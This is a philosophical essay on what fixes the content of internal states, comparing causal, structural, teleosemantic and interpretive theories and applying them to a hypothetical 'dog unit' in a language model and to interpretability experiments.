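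Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even logical words need such a link. An AND-gate is a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. It has the same structure as the rules for "and", but it might be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. They argue that a state that follows these rules means "and" only if the things it joins already express claims that can be true or false.

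The structure doesn't even determine whether the gate computes "and" or "or". If high voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, but if low voltage stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is. Any larger circuit built in this way also has a second consistent reading. But if the inputs are connected to sensors, so that one goes high when it rains and the other when it freezes, a high output indicates that it is both raining and freezing, whichever reading we choose.

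Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its text were the same too, training a model on it would plausibly produce the same weights. A defender of conceptual roles could reply that such a community is very unlikely. People often write that dogs bark because dogs do bark, so the things English* speakers write about would have to be arranged in much the same pattern as the things we write about. This reply seems fair, but it relies on a match between patterns in the text and patterns in the world, and that match needs its own theory.

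### Ramsey's job description challenge

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, separates the question of what a representation is about from the question of what makes something a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey pressed the second question in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to explain how it recognisably functions as one. He called this the job description challenge.

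A receptor is a state that reliably responds to some condition. Ramsey denied that this is enough to meet the challenge. When someone presses a doorbell, a small hammer moves and strikes the bell. The hammer's movement is an excellent sign of a visitor, but we can explain the whole device as a chain of causes. Saying that the hammer represents visitors to the bell adds nothing to that explanation.

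The dog unit's precision and recall show only that it is a good receptor. It would have a stronger claim to represent dogs if later layers of the network responded to it. Martínez notes that people can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Even if later layers do respond to the dog unit, its defender still has to show that it does more than pass on a cause, as the doorbell hammer does.

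Lee and Calder (2023) report in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* that Ramsey concluded that theories that explain thinking in terms of neural networks posit nothing sufficiently like a representation, while older theories based on manipulating symbols do. Other philosophers have disputed this conclusion, which concerned theories in cognitive science from long before today's language models. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, accept part of Ramsey's challenge. They agree that theories based on information and biological function count too many things as representations unless they also say what role a representing state plays. But they argue that states of both brains and plants play such a role. If they are right, a network could meet Ramsey's challenge without having anything like a mind.

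### Maps inside a system

Ramsey did think that maps and models meet the challenge, because we already understand what work they do. A mountaineer can plan a route on a map because the relations between points on the paper match the relations between places on the mountain. More exactly, a set of states corresponds structurally to a set of things if there is a way of pairing each state with a thing such that

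> a bears relation R to b if and only if f(a) bears relation S to f(b),

where a and b are states, f(a) and f(b) are the things paired with them, R is a relation between states, and S is a relation between things. R and S can be different relations. On paper, distance corresponds to distance, but a brain could use something else.

The standard example is place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the strength of the connections reflects how close the places are. According to several models of route planning, the rat can activate this network without moving and use it to find the shortest way to a goal. A place cell's firing correlates with a location, much as a receptor's firing correlates with a stimulus, but the explanation of the rat's planning depends on how the cells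 are related to each other.

Lee and Calder give four conditions that are together sufficient for this kind of representation:

1. The internal structure corresponds to something relevant to the task.
2. The correspondence guides what the system does.
3. The system can use the structure when the thing it corresponds to is absent.
4. The system can detect a mismatch between the two and correct it.

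They allow that there may be other ways to represent, so a state that fails these conditions isn't thereby shown to have no content.

The dog unit can't meet them on its own, but it might as part of a larger arrangement. Suppose the network also has units or directions for wolves, cats and trout, and the distances between them reflect how alike the animals are. The dog unit would then represent dogs because of its position among the others. To show this, a researcher would need to find that later layers use those distances, that the network can use the arrangement to plan a story before any dog appears in it, and that the network corrects itself when a "puppy" turns out to be a fox cub. The table of matches is not evidence for any of this.

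There is good evidence that some such correspondences exist in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that a model's activations for colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours in a standard scheme for measuring colour perception. Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" applied to positions in a grid made of text characters. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words in new grids, including rotated ones, while smaller models couldn't. Success on the rotated grids is hard to explain unless the model had learned how the directions relate to each other.

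### Newman's objection

Structural correspondence is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we learn only about the structure of the world from physics. Suppose four internal states fall in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 along some direction. We can pair each state with a different one of any four things, such as a shoe, the Moon, a tax return and a dog. We can then define a relation that holds between two of these things whenever the state paired with the first comes before the state paired with the second. The four things, ordered by this relation, now correspond perfectly to the states. The same method works for any structure, provided there are enough things to pair with its parts. So we learn almost nothing about the world if we are told only that some relation in it matches the relations between a system's states.

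*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that the objection applies only if we leave the relation unspecified. Its experiment compares which words are nearest neighbours in a language model with which are nearest neighbours in recordings of people's brain activity. The relation is the same in both and is fixed in advance, a remedy Newman himself suggested. The two sets of neighbours could easily have failed to match.

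This shows that the match is a real discovery, but not that it gives the model's states their content. A language model's states correspond to brain scans, but nobody thinks that the model represents brain scans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that two models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs. The researchers also chose which relations to compare. If the content is to belong to the system, something about the system has to determine which relations matter.

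### What a language model exploits

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that the relevant correspondence is the one the system exploits. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation and divides exploitation into two requirements.

The first requirement is that later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. If the colours of neurons happened to match some pattern in the world, they would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second requirement is that the match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its task. The distances between states of a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might be sensitive to the distances between its own states,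 but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Together the requirements are a good answer to Newman, since they limit which relations count both inside and outside the system.

They also expose a problem with the evidence from colours. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words have much the same structure as colours. A model might exploit only its match with the statistics, and its match with colours would then be a by-product. This is the structural version of the confound in which the dog unit responds to leads and vets.

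Williams finds some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between their states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector to its activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the output became "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it became "Mogadishu". This suggests the model uses a general relation between countries and capitals. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only raised the right city's rank among the model's possible outputs.

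Even if the model uses such a relation, it could be the one between countries and their capitals or the one between words that often occur together. To tell these apart, Williams proposes changing the geometry of a layer so that it fits one relation better than the other. The two relations are likely to differ for Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model relies on real capitals, improving the fit with real capitals should help its performance more than improving the fit with word co-occurrence.

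An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations away from the values the probes associated with the correct coordinates. The models became significantly worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing the activations towards the correct values helped only a little. This is better evidence than a correlation, but they didn't make a comparable change to the activations' fit with word statistics, so they couldn't show which correspondence the models used.

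Williams also objects to how they measured success. They counted an answer as successful if it was true, but both models had been trained only to predict text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing "Warsaw" for a while. A model that answered "Warsaw" would predict what people write, even though its answer was false. Williams thinks such a model has the task of producing probable text, whereas training on human judgements of whether answers are helpful and honest can give a model the task of getting facts right. A model trained only on prediction might still represent real capitals as a step towards predicting text, so its task doesn't determine what it represents. But on his account, we can't learn what counts as success for a model from its present structure, and we need to know this to tell which correspondence explains its success.

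## Normative theories: content as what a state is supposed to indicate

The table of the dog unit's firings doesn't show which firings are mistakes, and neither would a table covering every passage ever written. The larger table would give all the unit's correlations, but a mistake is a failure to meet a standard, and a list of correlations doesn't include that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. If they are right, a theory of content has to explain where the standard comes from.

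Normative theorists start from what a state is supposed to do, which most of them explain in terms of function. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and a heart that has stopped still has that function but fails to perform it. Theories that derive content from functions in this sense are called teleosemantics. Other normative theorists explain what a state is supposed to do in terms of the practices of a community whose members correct one another.

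### What a heart is for

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ryder compares it to a machine built to pump water out of a cistern. The machine thumps too, but its builder chose and arranged the parts to move water. Nobody designed the heart, but animals similarly have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. The noise made no difference to their ancestors' survival.

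An etiological theory defines a part's function by its history, as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. A part can therefore have a function it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer secrete any. Some versions count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying. Many teleosemanticists also count learning as a kind of selection, since trial and error preserves some habits and eliminates others.

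Ryder shows how this allows for error. Suppose a mutation makes some neurons in an animal's visual system sensitive to edges. The animal finds its way around better and leaves more offspring, and over generations this type of neuron spreads. If one of these neurons now fires at a bright flash, it falsely represents an edge, because responding to flashes did nothing to help the type spread. On a crude causal theory, the neuron's content would have to include flashes too.

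It is harder to say exactly what a state has the function of indicating. Philosophers usually use the frog as an example. When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, a state occurs in the frog's visual system, its tongue darts out, and it often gets a meal. The state might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing.

### Dretske: a state recruited for what it indicates

Dretske revised his theory in the 1980s so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He was especially interested in functions that come from learning. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of an animal that sees a light whenever there is a peanut on its right. The light causes an internal state, which at first has no particular effect on the animal's behavior. Then the animal happens to reach to the right while in this state and gets a peanut.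 The reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement, until the state reliably causes the movement.

As Stich summarises the theory, the state has come to cause the movement because of what it indicates, and its function is now to indicate it. If the light comes on one day when there is no peanut, the state misrepresents. Dretske's account also gives content a role in explanation. Nerve chemistry explains how the state moves the animal's arm, while the fact that the state indicated peanuts explains why the nerves came to be connected in that way.

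Dretske saw that functions might not be specific enough to give a state one content. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Selection favoured indicating both, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the direction of the field.

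In 1986 Dretske responded that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting something can represent it determinately. If there is no limit to the signs of food that a creature might learn to use, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of food. But this seems to deny determinate content to innate perception, and it is disputed whether it solves the problem even for creatures that learn. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

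The same problem arises with the frog. If every small dark moving thing near the pond was a fly, then the frog's state indicated both flies and small dark moving things, and selection favoured it for both. If some of them weren't flies, the state never indicated flies in Dretske's strict sense, which requires the probability of a fly, given the state, to be 1. The state could then have the function of indicating small dark moving things, but not of indicating flies.

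### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan avoids the strict requirement by looking at what happens after a state occurs. On her view, a representation comes between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to work together. To find the content of a state, we take three steps:

1. Identify the consumer and its function.
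2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers of this type performed that function and so helped to preserve the type.
3. Find what the state had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed in the usual way.

For example, a forager bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch are the dance's consumers. According to Shea, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The watching bees fly there, and flights like this fed earlier colonies because there was nectar there. Other dances correspond to other places by the same rule. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau applies this kind of analysis to vervet monkeys, which respond to one alarm call by running into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. Each call is true when the response to it would help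 a monkey survive.

On normative theories, a signal's content doesn't depend on how often the signal is right. Few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but that is still their function. Similarly, a state can represent that a predator is nearby even if it is false nine times out of ten, as long as responding to it when it was true saved enough ancestors.

The consumer of the frog's state is the system that controls its tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it succeeded in the past when the state corresponded to food. So on Millikan's theory, the state's content is that there is frog food at that place and time. The theory also handles the distality problem well. Light from a fly and an image on the retina helped cause the state, but the content concerns the food because only the food nourished the frog.

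Critics argue that Millikan's contents include too much. To feed, the frog also needed gravity, oxygen, an uninfected fly and no crow nearby. Her defenders can exclude gravity and oxygen because they are present whether or not the state occurs, but the absence of infection and crows is harder to exclude. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing a state about uninfected food only if it received signals that carried this information, and it doesn't. But the frog's eyes can't distinguish food from a dark pellet either, so she needs to explain why the same restriction doesn't exclude "food".

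The philosopher Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind, but a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation might never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly run into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this consequence, and one of her defenders, Carolyn Price, argues that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. It still seems more natural to say, as Pietroski does, that the kimu want to see red and that evolution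 explains why this has been good for them.

### Neander: what the producer responds to

Karen Neander bases content on the mechanism that produces a state. A visual system responds to red things by going into a certain state, and selection may have favoured it partly because it does this. It then has a response function. Put in terms of selection, her theory is that a perceptual state R represents C if two conditions hold:

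1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to nearer causes, this was because responding to them was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition deals with distality. The frog responds to patterns on its retina as a means of responding to things in front of it, not the other way around.

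Neander concludes that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for being so. The same reasoning rules out infections and crows as contents, and implies that the kimu represent red. The frog's state can still be false, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

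The three theories give different results when a frog snaps at a dark pellet that someone flicked past it. They also differ if a fault triggers the state when the frog sees a large, pale, motionless grub that is good to eat.

| Theory | Content of the state | Dark pellet | Pale grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled between "food" and "small dark moving thing" | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Frog food is here | False | True |
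| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is here | True | False |

Neander supports her answer with the science of vision. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, identify two principles behind her argument: a perceptual state must normally be sensitive to what it represents, and later processing must extract visual content from the retina. They object that someone who rejects causal theories of content would have no reason to accept the first principle, so it can't serve as a neutral test.

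Mendelovici and Bourget's main example is colour. Neander's theory implies that colour perception represents the ways in which surfaces reflect light. But a certain red looks more like violet than like yellow, even though the red and violet reflectances are each closer to the yellow reflectance than to each other. If colour perception represented reflectances, the colours it represents should resemble each other in the same pattern as the reflectances do. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that Neander may have described what cognitive scientists call representation, but not what we are aware of when we see a colour. Neander could accept that colour concepts have other contents, since her theory is about perception. It couldn't cover every thought anyway, because thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow.

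### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine what the frog's visual system represents. If all the flies near the pond are small dark moving things, and vice versa, then a frog that catches one also catches the other. We can describe its visual system as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things, and nothing in its selection history favours either description. If the content depends on which description we prefer, teleosemantics hasn't explained content in natural terms.

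The problem remains even if the properties don't always occur together, because selection favours a part for a series of effects. Neander illustrated this with antelopes that evolve a new shape of haemoglobin. They take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground, which improves their diet and helps them fight disease and reproduce. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects. Likewise, selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small dark moving things, helping to catch them, and so helping to feed the frog.

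This is a good objection to anyone who appeals to function without saying which effect fixes content. It is less effective against Neander, who picks the property the producer is sensitive to, and Millikan, who picks the one the consumer needs. Both can also explain why the content isn't "fly", since the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to its prey's insect order, and a beetle of the right size would feed the frog just as well.

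They still have to explain why their preferred effect is the right one. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez favours "fly", because it is the natural kind that explains why the other properties occur together so often. Karl Bergman thinks the content is indeterminate, much as it is vague where a hill ends, and that this explains why the argument has gone on so long. His view seems reasonable for the frog, so long as human beliefs aren't indeterminate in the same way, and he thinks there are good reasons to suppose they aren't.

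### Shea: the correlation that explains success

Shea thinks teleosemantics is the basis for a good account of simple signals like the bee dance, but is difficult to extend to brains. It is easy to see which bees in a hive are the consumers, but a brain may have no separate part that consumes any one state, because connections run forwards, backwards and sideways, and many states combine to produce a single action. General-purpose learning causes another difficulty. A person who hears a loon, a kind of waterbird, may learn to recognise its song. The function of the learning mechanism is to find patterns, which doesn't settle whether the new state represents loons, this particular loon, or a pattern of sound.

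Shea begins with the tasks that a whole system performs. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes does, if only minimally. Second, some process must have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation.

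The system must achieve these outcomes using internal states whose relations to the world it can exploit. These relations may be correlations or structural correspondences, like those between a map and the place it shows. Any state has many such relations, and Shea proposes that its content comes from the ones that directly explain how the system performs its task. A correlation does not qualify if it explains success only through another correlation.

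Suppose a fish hides under a stone whenever a certain state occurs in its brain. Of every 100 times this happens, 99 involve a particular pattern of shadow on its retina, 80 happen under a clear sky, and 30 involve a heron. The state represents a heron, even though it is wrong 70 times in 100, because its correlation with herons directly explains why hiding has kept the fish alive. The correlation with the shadow helps only because herons cast such shadows, and clear skies matter only because they make the shadows sharper. If the strongest correlation determined content, the state would represent the shadow instead. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) uses a similar case of predators and shadows.

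The same method can distinguish "dog" from "household pet". Suppose predicting the next word is one of the model's task functions, and the dog unit helps it predict "barked". The unit's correlation with dogs explains this directly, since "barked" follows in these passages because they are about dogs, while its correlation with household pets explains it only because all the pets in the corpus are dogs. If the unit instead helped predict "slept on the sofa", "household pet" would be the better label. If it helped equally with both, Shea's account might not determine which label is correct.

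Shea's account relies heavily on direct explanation. The presence of a hungry heron explains the value of hiding better than the presence of a heron does, because a heron that has just eaten may be harmless. Shea may therefore have the same problem with overly specific contents as Millikan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility, and reports that other critics find Shea's conditions for counting as a representation too weak. Even if some of these details remain unsettled, the account is clearly better than choosing whichever correlate is strongest.

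### Rules and communities

Evolution did not select anyone for knowing how to add 68 and 57, yet there is a right answer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work but did not endorse, that no fact about a single person can explain this. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant "quus":

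> x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If Jones meant quus, he should have answered 5. His past answers fit both rules. He may have told himself to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. We also can't say that Jones means whatever rule he is disposed to follow, because he is disposed to make slips in long sums, and these would then be correct, just as the cow at night became part of what the "horse" state meant. He also has no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

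On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact about Jones in isolation. People say that Jones means plus because his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct him when he slips. The standard comes from the community's practice. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed a related view, in which speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies these ideas to language models and argues that only the people who use a model's outputs can make them correct or incorrect. On this account, a model doesn't undertake commitments, however capable it is, because having a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can hold one to account. This seems to imply that the dog unit can't be wrong by any standard of its own.

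The communal view is plausible for words, since a person can misuse a word without knowing it. But it is unclear that a community can settle what "plus" means if Jones can't. Its members, too, have given only finitely many answers, so the sceptic can ask whether they all mean some version of quus that differs from plus for larger numbers. A whole community can also be wrong, as people were when they agreed that whales were fish. And a bee's dance can be wrong, sending others to an empty field, even though bees don't correct each other's dances.

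Millikan (1990), in *Truth, Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, agrees that anyone who thinks content is an objective, natural phenomenon must answer Kripke's sceptic. According to the course handout *Response to Kripke* (2020), she argues that someone who tries to follow a rule has the purpose of following it. If they could have this purpose only by representing it, they would need a further purpose to guide them in carrying it out, and so on without end. Millikan avoids this regress by allowing for purposes that nobody represents. A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. He doesn't know this rule, but his ancestors caught females by conforming to it, so conforming to it is one of his biological purposes.

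If no ancestral hoverfly ever met an image moving at one particular speed, a rule with an exception for that speed would fit all the ancestors' flights equally well, but the exception would not help explain why they caught females. This is a good reply for the hoverfly, but it is less clear that it helps with Jones, who learned to add by using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Millikan thinks that what a person learns can inherit a function from the mechanism that learned it, but Shea's example of the loon suggests that such functions may be too general to distinguish one rule from another.

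### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on an etiological theory his heart isn't for pumping and his brain has no functions. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs, not even false ones. Many people find this implication incredible, and Ryder thinks it is probably the most common reason for rejecting teleosemantics.

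Some teleosemanticists respond to the Swampman case by removing history from their account of function. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a part's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the part did it. Swampman's heart then has a function from the start, but critics have attacked this theory heavily. Millikan and Neander keep the history and deny that Swampman has beliefs. They compare content to water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was impossible. Ryder adds that Swampman has never met Davidson's mother, and few people would insist that he can think about her. Perhaps other thoughts also need the right kind of history.

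Papineau, by contrast, allows that Swampman might have beliefs, because he thinks teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that it is hard to see how content could consist in a history of selection if a creature could have content without one.

Shea's response is more satisfying. We use content to explain how a creature succeeds in dealing with its surroundings, and when Swampman first appears, nothing yet makes one result of his behaviour a success and another a failure. Once he starts finding food and learning from the results, some of his behaviour helps to keep him alive, and some of his habits persist because they worked. He then acquires functions, and with them contents. On this view he still lacks beliefs, but only for a short time. It also suggests that teleosemantics can rely on an individual's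 own past instead of millions of years of evolution.

### Whether functions are natural facts

Teleosemanticists want to explain content using only facts that don't already involve minds, so the functions they appeal to can't depend on anyone's purposes. On Robert Cummins's theory, however, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of a larger system that an investigator is trying to explain. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping blood and to a doctor's diagnosis by making noise. Which of these counts as its function depends on which activity someone is studying. If Cummins is right, a theory that bases content on function may make content depend on the investigator's interests too.

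Defenders of the etiological theory reply that Cummins can't adequately explain malfunction, since a stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation. Some of his supporters say that biologists don't need the idea of malfunction, and others say that a part malfunctions when it is atypical of its kind. The second answer seems wrong for some diseases, because an illness that damaged most hearts would make damaged hearts typical without making them healthy. The etiological theory avoids this result by appealing to the history of hearts, which is a fact whether or not anyone studies it.

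A different worry is that words like "supposed to" bring in values, and David Hume warned against deriving what ought to be from what is. Teleosemanticists answer that their norms are descriptive. A virus may have parts whose function is to get into human cells, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to let them in. Descriptive norms seem enough to explain why the frog's state can be false, but they don't explain why a person ought to give up a false belief. Brandom's account has an advantage here, because it holds that a speaker who makes a claim owes others a reason for it and can be obliged to withdraw it.

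## Interpretive views: content as a description chosen by the observer

Cummins thought that the function of a heart depends on what an investigator is trying to explain. Interpretivists think something similar about content. Suppose we know everything about what makes the dog unit fire, what its firing does to the rest of the network, and how the network came to be that way. Causal, contextual and normative theorists think that some of these facts determine whether the unit represents dogs or household pets, though they disagree about which facts. On an interpretive view, there may be no further fact about which one it represents. Several things correlate with the unit's firing, and people choose which to mention according to what they want to explain or predict.

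### Egan: the theory and the gloss

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, begins with a machine that adds. When it is in the physical states we pair with 2 and 3, it goes into the state we pair with 5. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into the types that matter to how it works, which are called vehicles. Another pairs those vehicles with numbers, which are their contents. Egan thinks vehicles are as real as genes, which biologists also pick out by what they do. But she doesn't think any natural relation is enough to determine what a vehicle in the brain represents.

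She calls the part of a scientific theory that does the explaining the theory proper. In computational neuroscience it has three parts:

1. The mathematical function that a system computes.
2. The algorithms, structures and processes that compute it.
3. The things in the system's normal environment that reliably go along with its internal states.

Egan argues that these are enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and sometimes fails. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a face, they are giving a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability they set out to explain. A gloss also helps them keep track of what happens inside the system and, early in a project, can serve as a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

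Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates Egan's view with cells in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain involved in recognising faces. Their activity correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On this view, a scientist who says that the cells represent faces has chosen the description that makes the link with face recognition clearest. Another description might suit a different purpose better.

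Egan treats the frog in the same way. Someone describing the frog's place in its environment can say that its state represents a fly, and someone explaining how its visual system works can say that the state represents a "small dark moving thing". In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that "food" suits an explanation of how the frog survives. The alternative "undetached fly parts" is not a problem for this view either, because scientists write in ordinary language, which favours "fly". The choice of gloss also determines whether a frog that snaps at a dark pellet has made a mistake.

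Interpretive views still limit which labels an observer can choose. Egan says that a system's states can represent share prices only if they track the market, which would take a miracle without a causal connection between the two. The scientist must also be able to explain how the system uses those states to exercise the ability in question. These requirements exclude chance matches and units that do nothing.

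### Dennett: patterns that support prediction

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that if we can reliably predict a system by assuming it has beliefs and goals, there is no deeper question about whether it really has them. For example, we can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, even if we know nothing about its circuits. His paper *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that beliefs and goals attributed in this way are not fictions. On his account, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

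Dennett was mainly interested in the beliefs of whole people, animals and machines, but we can apply his test to the dog unit. Listing which 500 of the 10,000 passages make the unit fire takes about 2,860 bits in the most compact code. Someone who can already tell which passages are about dogs needs to list only the 100 exceptions, which takes about 680 bits. So the pattern is real, though imperfect, but "household pet" saves exactly as many bits as "dog".

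Dennett also described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which put the machine in the same internal state as quarters do. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but it is what the machine is for in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about which coin the internal state really meant, and that the same was true of human thoughts, with natural selection in place of the owner.

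Egan denies that her view is interpretivism as people normally understand it, citing Dennett's book as an example of that position. On her view, vehicles have their causal effects however anyone interprets them. Dennett also justifies a description by the predictions it supports, whereas Egan leaves prediction to the theory proper and uses the gloss to relate that theory to our interests.

### Using the world to model the brain

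In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what scientists gain by talking about representation, and leaves open whether a representation relation exists. Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer can treat its electrical states as representing 0s and 1s, guess that some part is an AND-gate, and then check whether it behaves like one. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in a similar way. By treating one of its parts as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion, they could use astronomy to model how that part moves.

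Richmond thinks neuroscientists do this with the brain. An object's visible features are related to whether it is a face. When neuroscientists say that some cells represent faces, they propose that the brain's activity mirrors this relationship, and the proposal succeeds if it leads to an accurate causal model.

This proposal gives scientists a way to deal with confounds without first defining representation. Neuroscientists have debated whether place cells represent where an animal is or which way it intends to turn, since their activity correlates with both. But it correlates with the intended turn only because the animals tend to move to one side when they are about to turn. Richmond thinks this is enough reason to model the cells in terms of location. If the dog unit fired on leads only when they were attached to a dog, we could reject "lead" as its label for the same kind of reason.

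Richmond treats errors as cases that scientists set aside to keep a model simple. If someone sees a face in an electrical socket, a scientist studying how people recognise faces can call it a mistake and ignore it. Another scientist might find such cases revealing and include them in the model.

### Dissolving the coincidence problem

Interpretive theorists agree that co-occurrence is not enough to justify a label, which also needs other support, such as a causal connection and a role in what the network does. But they think that several labels may still fit even with all this support, and that no hidden fact makes one of them correct. The coincidence problem assumes that there must be such a fact, so they reject the problem rather than try to solve it.

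A researcher can therefore call the unit a dog unit when explaining why the model writes "barked". A colleague studying how the model writes about homes can call it a household-pet unit on the same evidence, and neither is mistaken. This view fits well with how researchers work, since they label neurons even though philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of content.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent even though they do represent something. So our inability to settle on one content doesn't show that content is only a matter of choice. A content's plausibility depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it belongs to. This seems right, but Egan accepts many of the same constraints. They disagree about whether anything other than our interests can decide between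 the labels that fit those constraints.

### Neander's dilemma for pragmatists

Egan's view is a form of content pragmatism, which holds that the right content to ascribe depends partly on the purposes of the person ascribing it. Neander argues in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that this position is hard to keep separate from three others. Dualists about content think it is a basic feature that nothing else explains. Eliminativists think content doesn't exist and that science should stop mentioning it. Naturalists, including Neander, think content is real and derives from facts that don't themselves involve content.

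Neander's first worry is that purposes have content too. A scientist who aims to explain vision is in a state that is about vision. If the scientist's aims help determine the right content for the frog's state, the pragmatist has to explain the content of those aims, because leaving it unexplained looks like dualism.

Neander then asks whether ascriptions of content will still be useful once science has gone as far as it can. If they won't, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who accepts them for now. If they will, it is hard to see why content isn't real. Saying that different purposes call for different contents doesn't help the pragmatist. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe a toad's place in its environment, but the toad doesn't need to represent anything as prey. Some ascriptions also complement each other, as when one state represents both what a target looks like and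 where it is. If two equally good methods did support different contents, Neander thinks the state might really have one content relative to each method.

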